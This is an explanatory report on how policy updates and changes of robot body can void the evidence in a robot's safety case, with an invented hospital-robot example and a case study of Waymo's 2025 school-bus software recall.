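# Whether a robot's safety case survives an update to its policy or a change of body

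## What are a safety case and a shared robot policy?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Engineers also write them for aircraft, railways and military equipment. The people who want to run the system make the argument, which gives those who have to accept the risk, such as a regulator or a customer, something definite to check and dispute.

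Many robots now run on a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Its maker retrains it often and may ship it to several kinds of machine. The evidence in a safety case comes from tests on a particular machine at a particular time, so it may eventually describe an older policy or a different robot from the one in use.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. The top of the tree is a claim about the system. A strategy splits this claim into smaller ones, and engineers keep splitting until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each claim. The tree also includes context, which specifies the machine, site and task a claim covers, and assumptions, which the argument takes as true without showing them.

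Suppose a warehouse wants to run a two-armed packing robot beside its staff. A fragment of this hypothetical robot's case might look like this:

- Claim: the robot is acceptably safe to work next to the packers at station 4.
  - Context: one model of robot with two-finger grippers, items under 2 kg, trained adult staff.
  - Strategy: go through the hazards in the risk analysis and show that the risk from each is acceptably low.
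    - Claim A: if an arm touches a person, the force stays below the agreed limit.
      - Evidence: force-gauge readings from this arm and gripper at full speed.
    - Claim B: the robot does not close a box on somebody's hand.
      - Evidence: 1,000 trials with a dummy hand, all with version 12 of the policy.
      - Assumption: the cameras sit where they sat during the trials.

This kind of argument is valid only while its context stays the same. Here, the force readings come from one arm and gripper, and the dummy-hand trials tested one version of the software.

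For conventional software, an engineer could support claim B partly by pointing to a detailed specification and the code that implements it. Paterson and colleagues explain that machine learning largely replaces the specification with a representative set of data, so the safety case has to cover the data and the training as well as the finished program. Their method, AMLAS, does this in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. They designed it mainly for components that learn offline from labelled examples, and for traditional networks more than for generative models. Shared robot policies often contain a language model, so AMLAS fits them only loosely.

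Their worked example, a road-sign detector for a self-driving car, still helps separate safety from performance. The detector's accuracy can't be used to judge safety without knowing the vehicle, the road and the hazard. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. But it can also recognise a sign perfectly and cause a crash, if the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway and the car brakes hard on the main carriageway.

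### How a policy moves a robot

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe them as general-purpose policies built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that reads images and text and produces text. Much of the robot's ability to recognise a teapot or parse a request comes from the vision-language model's training on web-scale data.

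At time $t$, the policy receives an observation $o_t$ (camera images and joint positions) and an instruction $g$. It outputs a short sequence of future movements, called an "action chunk", $A_t = (a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The robot carries out the chunk, and the policy then computes the next one from a new observation. On the two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each action is a set of target joint positions, and the robot follows 30 actions a second.

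Their policy has two parts. A vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" generates the movements. In training, engineers blend a recorded action chunk $a^1$ with random noise $a^0$, giving $(1-w)a^0 + w a^1$ for some $w$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the direction $a^1 - a^0$ from the noise to the recorded chunk. In use, the action expert starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to produce a chunk. Because the noise differs each time, the same scene can produce somewhat different movements on different attempts, so a single successful trial proves little.

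Researchers write the policy as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$, the probability of each action chunk $A_t$ given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $g$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, which are often billions of numbers. A version (papers say "checkpoint") is one fixed set of these weights, and a policy update replaces one version with another on robots already in use. No single weight corresponds to "keep clear of hands", so an engineer cannot compare two versions line by line the way they could with ordinary code.

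The weights don't have to be stored on the robot. In October 2026 the American start-up Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* describes such services as taking in camera and other sensor data and returning a list of actions. The firm that has to write the safety case may therefore never have a copy of the program it covers.

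### One policy, several bodies

A robot's body, which the papers call its "embodiment", is the physical machine, including its arms, hands, sensors, motors and mass. One policy comes to control several bodies in two stages. The maker first trains it jointly on recordings from many tasks and robots, along with some data that involves no robot. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours of data from people using handheld grippers with cameras attached, then carried the training over to wheeled and two-armed machines.

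The second stage is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small amount of data from the new body. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically under 200 examples, even when the shape, sensors and number of joints differ drastically. Occasionally the maker uses no new data for a task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts on an industrial arm for which it had no folding recordings.

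When a maker fine-tunes a shared policy once for a humanoid and once for a pair of industrial arms, the two robots run different weights derived from the same original, so the phrase "one policy" is imprecise.

### What changes on a robot in use

A robot in service can undergo at least six kinds of change, and some of them leave the weights alone:

- The maker retrains the policy on data from the fleet. The task and the body stay the same.
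- The maker or the customer fine-tunes it for a task. Apptronik, which builds the Apollo 2 humanoid, credits a few weeks of further training with marked improvements before the robot went to work sorting parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) recounts.
- A new base model arrives, and everything learned changes at once. Physical Intelligence has brought out a generation roughly every six months since October 2024. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026, and its successor, the subject of Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), on November 10.
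- Somebody alters the pre-processing, the code that resizes images or evens out their brightness before the policy receives them. The weights are identical but their input is not, and the policy's version number gives no hint of it.
- A technician fits a new hand or sensor. Luo and colleagues mention the case of a learned fix that stops working once the gripper is different.
- The policy moves to a new body.

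Robots also change without anyone deciding to change them. Grippers wear down and calibration drifts, so even a robot that receives no updates gradually becomes different from the one in the test report.

Makers update this often because robot data is scarce and working robots produce it. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. More data also improves performance. The Decoder reports that as Xiaomi enlarged its training set, success in unfamiliar settings rose from about 25% to 75%. A working fleet records the objects and mistakes that the next version has to handle.

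Wang and colleagues ran this loop with 16 robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot, on eight tasks that included restocking shelves and brewing tea. The robots uploaded their attempts, and a central computer trained the shared policy on the pooled data and sent new weights to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of experience, the policy averaged a score of 0.95 out of 1. The team froze the vision-language backbone during the live phase and changed only the action expert, which limits what an update can alter. Operators could take over when a robot went wrong. However, the published procedure has no acceptance test between training a version and releasing it, which is the step that would matter most to a safety case.

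In October, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) described a larger system, in which 96 robots share a policy served from the cloud. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For every failure, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more heavily on what the robots did there. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Robots in such a fleet may run different versions of the policy at the same time, but each reply from the cloud is labeled with the version that produced it, so there is at least a record of which version controlled which robot.

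Commercial fleets run a slower form of the same loop. Weave's robots fold laundry for paying customers around San Francisco. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that adding Weave's data to the base model's training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. At Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, remote staff step in when the robot gets stuck, and their corrections are used to train the next model.

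These are real gains, but only in task completion. Both research fleets trained on a signal of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so a version that succeeded more often by reaching faster or gripping harder would count as an improvement.

### Three kinds of safety

Safety also needs to be divided into kinds, because an update can leave one kind intact and damage another. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division that works well here, though it is a position paper and its division has no official standing.

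Action safety means keeping the robot within physical limits, so that it doesn't collide with anything, use excessive force or move a joint past its stop. Engineers understand action safety fairly well and can write most of it down as numbers. Claim A in the packing robot's case is an action safety claim.

Decision safety concerns whether an act is right in its context. A robot can set a soft toy on a hot stove gently, without touching anyone or exceeding any force limit. A mechanism that checks only distances and forces can't detect the danger in this, or in passing someone a knife. The problem rarely came up before robots ran on models with broad knowledge and followed open-ended instructions, because earlier robots had a fixed list of things they could do.

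Human-centred safety depends on whether the people nearby find the robot predictable and understandable enough to work around over weeks and months. It can fail even when the other two kinds of safety hold. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 was 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor in Google DeepMind's tests. A packer who has learned the old rhythm and reaches into the box between two movements faces a different hazard at the new speed, even if the arm never exceeds its force limit.

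In a safety case, evidence from force readings depends heavily on the robot's body, and evidence of good judgement about stoves and knives depends mostly on the policy's weights. Evidence of predictability depends on both, and on what the staff are used to.

So we need to know whether the packing robot's safety case survives when the maker replaces version 12 of the policy with version 13, and whether it survives when the policy moves to a robot with different arms, hands or sensors.

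## What does a policy update break in a safety case?

When the packing robot's maker replaces version 12 of its policy with version 13, the 1,000 trials with a dummy hand stop being evidence about the robot at station 4, because they tested version 12. Most of the damage from an update is of this kind, where a sound test describes a program that no longer runs. The rest is harder to spot, because some force limits, alarms and emergency routines depend on the policy even though they are separate from it.

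### Why a small retraining differs from a small code change

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's safety claims cover a specific policy, body and set of operating conditions. The same is true of any machine, but with a learned policy an engineer can do little to narrow down the effects of a change.

When a programmer fixes a routine in ordinary software, such as one that rounds a box's weight, they can list every function that uses it and show that the braking code isn't among them. Engineers then rerun the tests of the affected functions and keep the earlier result of the brake test. This method can miss effects, since timing or shared memory may link functions that look separate, but it usually leaves much less to retest.

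Retraining a policy produces no such list:

1. The maker adds new recordings, say of a robot picking up slippery bags.
2. The training program compares the policy's movements with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
3. Many of the same weights also produce the robot's movements around boxes, drawers and doors, so those movements can change too.
4. Nobody learns by how much unless boxes, drawers and doors are also in the tests.

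Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues wrote in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. The old safety case may therefore no longer hold, and current practice would require a full assessment and a new case. *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls this burden the "retraining tax". Its example is a policy that fails on one unfamiliar container, with one camera and one kind of grasp. Repairing this local fault creates a new version of the policy, so the maker has to recheck what the old version could already do. The burden grows as the policy gains abilities.

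*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of component in a simulated vehicle. A learned controller drives, and a "shield", a program with explicit rules, overrides its unsafe commands. The rules contain the vehicle's mass and braking force as named numbers, so an engineer who changes the brakes can find the affected rule and correct it. The engineer can't trace the change to a specific part of the learned controller, so the team can only measure the controller's behaviour, such as how often it reaches the goal, and retrain it if the figure falls below a threshold.

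Retraining a policy on new tasks can drastically degrade its old skills. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught the π0.5 policy five single-arm tasks on a real robot, one after another, and scored each task out of 100. Separate policies, each trained on just one task, scored 100 and 97.5 on the first two. After plain training on all five, the shared policy scored 20 and 0 on those two tasks and 85 on the last. On a set of two-armed tasks, the final scores on the first two were 0 and 5.

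### When this argument is too strong

Those scores are close to a worst case, because each round of training used no data from the earlier tasks. When Zhu and colleagues mixed some old recordings into each round, a technique called "replay", the first two single-arm tasks finished with scores of 100 and 95. Keeping 2% of the recordings prevented any average loss, but with 0.2% the earlier tasks lost about nine points.

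*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is even more optimistic, and attributes the resistance to forgetting to strong pretraining and a little replay. Zhu and colleagues object that such findings come from simulated tasks that resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. But both works find that replay helps, so a competently run update probably keeps most of the old skills, though an engineer can't rule out a change in any of the robot's behavior.

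A safety case needs more than a good forecast of a robot's skills. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews updates to world models, networks that predict what will follow from a robot's action. It finds some evidence of a risk of regression, but little evidence on whether a robot stays safe through repeated updates, because the studies measure task scores rather than harm. Luo and colleagues also point out that a new version can do better on average while failing in cases that the old one handled.

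Makers can limit the reach of an update in several ways, and each saves a different part of the evidence.

Freezing layers during an update keeps earlier tests of those layers valid. If the vision-language backbone doesn't change, as in the AgiBot fleet's live training, it gives the same output for the same image. Picardi and colleagues would use this to keep part of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest. However, the unfrozen part generates the movements, and a robot that moves differently also points its cameras at different things, so freezing preserves little of the evidence about what the robot does.

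An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the maker trains while leaving the original ones alone. If the robot switches the adapter on for only one task, every other task runs on the old weights and can keep its evidence, as long as the switch is reliable. An adapter that is always on can affect every task. *Teach and Grow* accepts that adapters reduce the burden of retraining but argues that they don't remove it, and proposes separate "skill blocks" that engineers can test one at a time. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a similar design, but each skill is still a learned policy with some randomness, so the decision to accept a new one is based on a sample of trials. Its acceptance test rejected one in five harmless candidates.

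Restricting a robot's tasks makes it easier to replace the evidence that a policy update invalidates. A robot that does one job at one station has few behaviours, so the maker can retest them all after each update.

### An invented example: a hospital supply robot

The robot in this example and all its figures are invented. It has wheels and two arms, and at night it moves cartons from a trolley to the shelves of a hospital's supply rooms while nurses come and go. Its safety case is based on version 7 of the policy. The maker then retrains the policy on three months of recordings from several hospitals and ships it as version 8, so that the robot can also handle saline. Saline comes in soft bags and heavy cartons. The body, sensors and safety hardware stay the same.

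In the table, "void" means that a result no longer supports a claim about the robot in use. Version 8 may well be safer than version 7, but nobody has shown that yet.

| Evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis: a list of the ways the robot could hurt someone | Needs a check | Trapped fingers and falling cartons are still possible. Burst bags and wet floors are new, and version 8 may move in ways the list doesn't cover. |
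| Emergency-stop test: the robot stops within 20 cm at top speed with the heaviest permitted load | Still valid | The button cuts motor power without involving the policy, and separate hardware limits the speed. |
| Grip-force limit: 20 newtons | Needs a check | The limit holds if the motor controller enforces it in newtons. It may fail if software applies it to the policy's raw output. |
| Collision tests: 200 runs in which version 7 bumped into a padded dummy | Void | Version 7 determined the speed and posture at contact. The readings still show how hard this arm hits at those speeds. |
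| Person-detection accuracy: 99.5% on recorded images | Needs a check | The detector is a separate, unchanged network, but version 8 may block its camera with cartons more often. |
| Monitor threshold: an alarm when the risk score passes 0.7 | Void | The score depends on numbers from inside the policy, and engineers chose 0.7 from version 7's runs. |
| Task trials: 600 restocking runs | Void | They measured version 7. They remain useful as a baseline for comparison. |
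| Field hours: 4,000 hours without an injury | Void | Version 7 was in control, among staff who knew its habits. The logs still show how often people walk in. |

A simple way to sort such a list is to ask whether each test would have given the same result with a different policy in control. Here, only the emergency-stop test clearly would have.

Two 2026 surveys do this exercise more systematically. Luo and colleagues list what an update can change and the assumption that each change endangers. A new policy may exceed the speeds, delays or uncertainties that engineers designed the controller for. Luo and colleagues therefore advise rechecking limits and timing and then running monitored trials, though these can still miss hidden contacts. A change to stored skills or to the reset routine, which returns the robot to its starting position, may leave the robot somewhere it can't recover from.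 In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask for tests of an adapted policy in the old conditions as well as the new ones. The hospital would therefore have to test version 8 on ordinary cartons again as well as on saline.

Both lists are sensible, but Luo and colleagues inferred their requirements from reported failures, and Zhou and colleagues describe the checks as their own synthesis. Neither list comes from following a real robot through several updates.

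### A limit whose units change

Policies usually don't output newtons or degrees. Before training, engineers rescale each kind of command so that most values lie between −1 and 1, a step called "action normalisation". Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give the usual formula, shown here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde{a} = 2\,\frac{a - q_{01}}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1$$

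Here $a$ is the physical command and $\tilde{a}$ is its rescaled value. The statistics $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the values below which 1% and 99% of the commands in the training data fall. When the robot runs, its software reverses the step:

$$a = q_{01} + \frac{\tilde{a} + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

Suppose the grip commands in version 7's data ran from 5 to 25 newtons, and an engineer set the 20-newton limit by capping the policy's output at 0.5. The formula gives $5 + 0.75 \times 20 = 20$ newtons. The heavy saline cartons then raise the top of the range in version 8's data to 45 newtons, and the training software recomputes the statistics. The same cap now allows $5 + 0.75 \times 40 = 35$ newtons. The setting is still 0.5, so a reviewer comparing the old and new configuration files would find nothing wrong with it.

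Engineers can catch this before the robot moves. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, derives the exact size of the shift from the two sets of statistics, without running the policy. To test whether such shifts matter, Tai took recorded movements that had succeeded in simulation and decoded them with statistics from a related dataset. Successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 on one group of tasks, and from 26 out of 26 to 0 on another. A live policy might have recovered some of these attempts by correcting its errors, which a recording can't do. Tai also didn't test any hardware.

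Using real arms, Hong and colleagues trained π0.5 on sequences of five tasks and compared ways of handling the statistics, running ten trials for each score. Recomputing the statistics at every stage gave a final average of 59.0 out of 100, and the earlier tasks lost an average of 22.7 points. Fixing them in advance from eight calibration recordings gave 95.3. All the policies trained with replay of old data, so replay alone didn't protect the old skills.

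Freezing the statistics is therefore a good default, but the range has to suit the robot's future work. When the team set the range from the first task alone, the average score was 77.0. A range 2.5 times too wide lowered scores by about 24 points in the two sequences where they tried it. A maker may eventually need to change the range, and Luo and colleagues conclude that any limit stated in the old units would then need rechecking. Their conclusion is an inference, since Hong and colleagues measured task scores, not breaches of a force limit, but it follows directly from the formula.

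### A monitor tuned to the old policy

While a robot performs a task, a failure monitor scores the risk that the attempt is going wrong and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some monitors take their input from the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. A policy update changes the network's weights and therefore its activations, so a score of 0.7 may no longer indicate the same level of risk.

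A policy update can break a failure detector in two ways. If the update raises all the scores, the alarm sounds too often, and engineers can fix that by raising the threshold. But if failing attempts no longer score higher than successful ones, no threshold can separate them.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, looked for this loss of ranking in 434 recorded runs by four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. They calculated how often a failing run reached a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. For a fixed monitor, the result was 0.62 on the task it was built for and 0.536 after a switch to another task, which had its own fine-tuned weights.

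The size of that drop is not very informative. The task and the weights changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of new weights. One of the four models showed no drop, and 0.62 is a weak score to begin with, from a monitor trained on only ten runs. Still, the result shows that engineers can't assume a monitor will keep working after such a change.

The team's remedy was to let the monitor relearn its final layer from the outcome of each run. After a switch, this raised the average score to 0.656. The learning monitor and the fixed one both scored 0.53 over the first ten runs, and the learning monitor pulled clearly ahead only later, with 0.71 against 0.51 in runs 21 to 30. Protection was therefore weakest immediately after the change, when people also know least about how the new version fails. A monitor that keeps learning also needs new tests, because its old results no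 longer apply.

Zhou and colleagues warn against raising an alarm threshold just to stop the alarms. Suppose version 8 sets off the hospital's alarm thirty times a night, and a manager raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. The alarms stop, but nobody has checked whether they were false. Recalibration requires runs by the new version, with a record of which ones failed.

### A fallback for the wrong situation

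A fallback is what the robot does when the monitor raises an alarm or no safe command is available. Often the robot stops. Gao and colleagues note that stopping can itself be dangerous, because a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power may release a load. Whether a stop is safe depends on what the robot was doing at the time, which a policy update changes.

Suppose the hospital robot's fallback is to brake and lock its arms. Engineers tested it with version 7 of the policy, which carried one carton close to the body. Version 8 has learned to save time by carrying two cartons at arm's length. The fallback code hasn't changed, but braking hard in this posture could tip the robot over. The emergency-stop test is still evidence that the button works and that the robot stops in time, but nobody has tested the separate claim that stopping is harmless in the new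 posture.

The extra carton also affects any rule that calculates braking distance. Stolz and colleagues use the standard formula $mv^2/(2F)$, where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed and $F$ the braking force. If the load makes the robot 20% heavier, its braking distance grows by 20%, and a shield that still uses the old mass underestimates that distance.

Sometimes the fallback is a human operator. Gao and colleagues point out that if the operator needs longer to take over than the situation allows, the robot must have a safe way to wait. A faster version of the policy leaves the operator less time, even if the handover procedure is the same.

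They also single out policies that adjust the arm's stiffness or add small corrections to a conventional controller's commands. After an update, the new stiffness values or corrections can make the arm unstable even if the controller's design hasn't changed, so an earlier proof of stability may not cover them.

Gao and colleagues therefore want release tests to run the new policy together with its monitor, its fallback and the filter that blocks unsafe commands, and Zhou and colleagues ask for much the same. Separate tests can all pass while the combination fails. For example, a monitor that gives half a second's warning is too late for a fallback that needs a full second. Luo and colleagues add a record of which checks ran against which component versions, with a rule that marks a check as stale when something it depends on changes.

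### Staff who expect the old robot

None of the eight items in the table concerns the nurses. Gao and colleagues also leave the people around the robot out of their account of safety after updates, and there is little direct evidence on how updates affect them. But a nurse can face the same danger as the packer who had learned to reach into the box between two movements. A habit that was safe around version 7 may be dangerous around version 8, even if version 8 does better on every measure in the task trials.

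Remote operators have the same problem. If version 7 often dropped shrink-wrapped cartons, its operators learned to watch those closely and relax the rest of the time. Version 8 may handle shrink-wrap perfectly but fail at something the operators have learned not to watch.

This also makes the 4,000 field hours harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the records omit human interventions, a policy can appear safe on its own when people were helping it. Some of the hospital's injury-free hours may be due to nurses who stepped aside in time because they knew what version 7 was about to do.

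## What happened when a driverless-car fleet received a faulty update?

In August 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, released an update after which some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. There is little public evidence about updates to working robots, but driverless cars are better documented, partly because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo had also published an account of how it decides that a release is safe three months before the faulty one, so we can compare that process with a faulty release that passed it.

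### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's staff list the twelve criteria they use to judge a release. Six concern how the car drives:

- avoiding collisions in test scenarios where another road user causes the danger
- predicted collisions per million miles
- improper stops and delays to other traffic
- obeying the rules of the road
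- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations with a high potential for injury

The other six cover the car's engineering: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks against written requirements, the severity of known bugs, tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring of cars in service.

For its criterion on predicted collisions, Waymo combines real and simulated collisions and near misses from testing and past service. It compares the resulting rate with a human benchmark and, to check for regressions, with earlier releases. Engineers also turn each rule of the road into testable requirements and set minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, they also compare a predicted rate, such as successes per encounter, with a target.

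Each approval covers a specific configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform and for one use, such as taxi rides. New vehicle models go through the same review, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. Waymo can still use service data from earlier releases it considers relevant, for example to spot trends and regressions.

Every criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior managers reads the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also decides in what conditions the cars may drive, how fast the software spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may cover and how those miles are divided between cities. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how close any release came to failing.

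Waymo's safety case is separate from these reviews. Its central claim is that the process, if Waymo applies it consistently and rigorously, will keep the cars acceptably safe both at launch and through later releases. Each release brings its own test results and the argument about the process carries over, so an update doesn't void the safety case the way version 8 of the policy voided the hospital robot's trials. This design is appealing for any machine whose software changes often, but a release that passes review and then proves faulty is evidence against the claim that also supports every later release.

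### From release to recall

The main source for what went wrong is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed and filed with the regulator. The table adds one event, the opening of the regulator's inquiry on October 17.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the new release for its driverless cars. |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use across the fleet. |
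| September 22 | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus has pulled in its stop arm. |
| September 25 | A car receives the first of 12 traffic citations that Waymo later links to the defect. |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and write a software change. |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry. |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. |
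| November 5–17 | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages. |
| November 14 | A car receives the last of the 12 citations. |
| December 2 | The Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour. It owned all the cars and had finished installing the fix two weeks before it decided on the recall, so none of them had to visit a garage.

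### Why an old feature went wrong

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had been in the software before August, apparently without causing this problem. The August release changed something else, the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. As Waymo describes it, the failure went like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
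2. Using the new predictions, the software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature then had a reason to get the car moving.
4. The car drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading.

Waymo hasn't said in the recall report which predictions changed. The company presumably adopted the new method because it did better on some measure, and it may well have been more accurate overall. A component can improve by its own measure and still make the system worse if another component responds badly to the new output. The hospital robot's grip limit failed in a similar way when the cap stayed at 0.5 but the range it applied to changed.

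A change impact analysis has to list the components an engineer has edited and trace the output of each one to everything that uses it. Here that would have led from the prediction method to the feature for priority vehicles, and then to a test at a stopped school bus. The need for that particular test is easier to see in hindsight, because predictions about other road users probably feed a large share of a car's decisions, and the full list of things to retest would have been long.

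Waymo's fix changed the order of priority between two separate functions, so that staying stopped for a school bus now outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. The maker of a robot that runs on a single learned policy may have no separate functions to reorder, and would then have to retrain the policy or add a rule outside it.

The hotfix was itself an update, so it needed its own evidence. Only six days passed between the decision and the first installations. Waymo states that validation succeeded in that time but gives no details. The same release contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which were probably good for children but make it harder to isolate the effect of the change in priorities.

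### Why the review may have missed it

The recall report doesn't explain how the August release got through the twelve criteria, so what follows is inference from the published process.

The comparison of predicted collisions could easily have missed the fault, because a release can break the law around school buses more often than its predecessor and still have the same predicted collision rate. No car hit anyone as a result of the defect, and Waymo says the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people still worked as they drove past the buses.

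The criterion on the rules of the road is the one best suited to catching such a fault. It could have missed the fault if the scenarios didn't include the situations that set off the new predictions, or if the behaviour was too rare to show up in them. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars met thousands of school buses a week, so a few violations a week would be a small fraction of encounters.

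Two of the criteria also conflict at a stopped school bus, because one penalises delays to other vehicles and the other penalises leaving too soon. A release that waits less could improve on the first while getting worse on the second. The public record does not show that this influenced the August decision. But the defect came from the same conflict in the car's driving decisions, and a team that reviews each criterion separately would need a specific test of that conflict.

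A staged rollout should catch some of what the tests miss. About four weeks passed between the release date and broad deployment, but the first event that Waymo knows of came after broad deployment. A rough calculation suggests that citations were too infrequent to reveal the problem earlier. The 12 citations fell within 50 days, or about 1.7 a week across the whole fleet. If an early stage had covered a tenth of the cars (an invented figure), Waymo could have expected about one citation every six weeks. Citations undercount the real events, because somebody has to record the car and report it. A rollout that relied on complaints would probably have found nothing, but an automatic search of the cars' logs for every departure from a bus with its stop arm out would have had a better chance.

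### How the fault came to light

Waymo's monitoring of its cars in service detected the September 22 event, for which nobody had issued a citation, but the company took longer to recognise the pattern. It decided on the hotfix 38 days after that event and finished installing it 56 days after it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which makes roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

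People outside the company were also finding violations at the time. NHTSA opened its inquiry because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22. The car came out of a side street and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The first event in Waymo's chronology has the same date but a different description, and neither document identifies the two as the same incident. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened earlier, given how many miles the cars had driven.

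According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its own buses. The district found a series of violations. In its chronology, Waymo credits its engineers' analysis of rising event rates in October and doesn't mention the federal inquiry, so it's unclear how much outside pressure sped up the response. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later.

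The district and the company judged the cars by different standards. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and that its November software already did better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year, according to a figure from Peña quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

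Both positions leave out the most important comparison after an update, which is with the previous version. A car can drive better than humans and still drive worse than it did in July. Waymo itself said the rate of these events had gone up, which would have been a reason to act even if the new rate was lower than a human driver's.

School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, and the police receive the footage. A hospital supply room has no comparable outside monitoring. If version 8 of its policy made the hospital robot reach past nurses a little too soon, the maker's own monitoring might be the only way to find out.

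### Violations that the defect may not explain

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. That is seven more than Waymo linked to the defect across its whole fleet. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had counted nine since May 2025.

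Timing may explain part of the gap. Atlanta's count starts three months before the faulty release and Austin's starts a day before it, so older software may have caused some of the violations. Others don't appear to match the recalled defect. Waymo's description covers cars that had stopped or were stopping, but in School Transportation News's *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, a district official said some cars hadn't stopped before approaching the bus. The districts' lists may also include violations that weren't cited or that Waymo hasn't traced to a cause.

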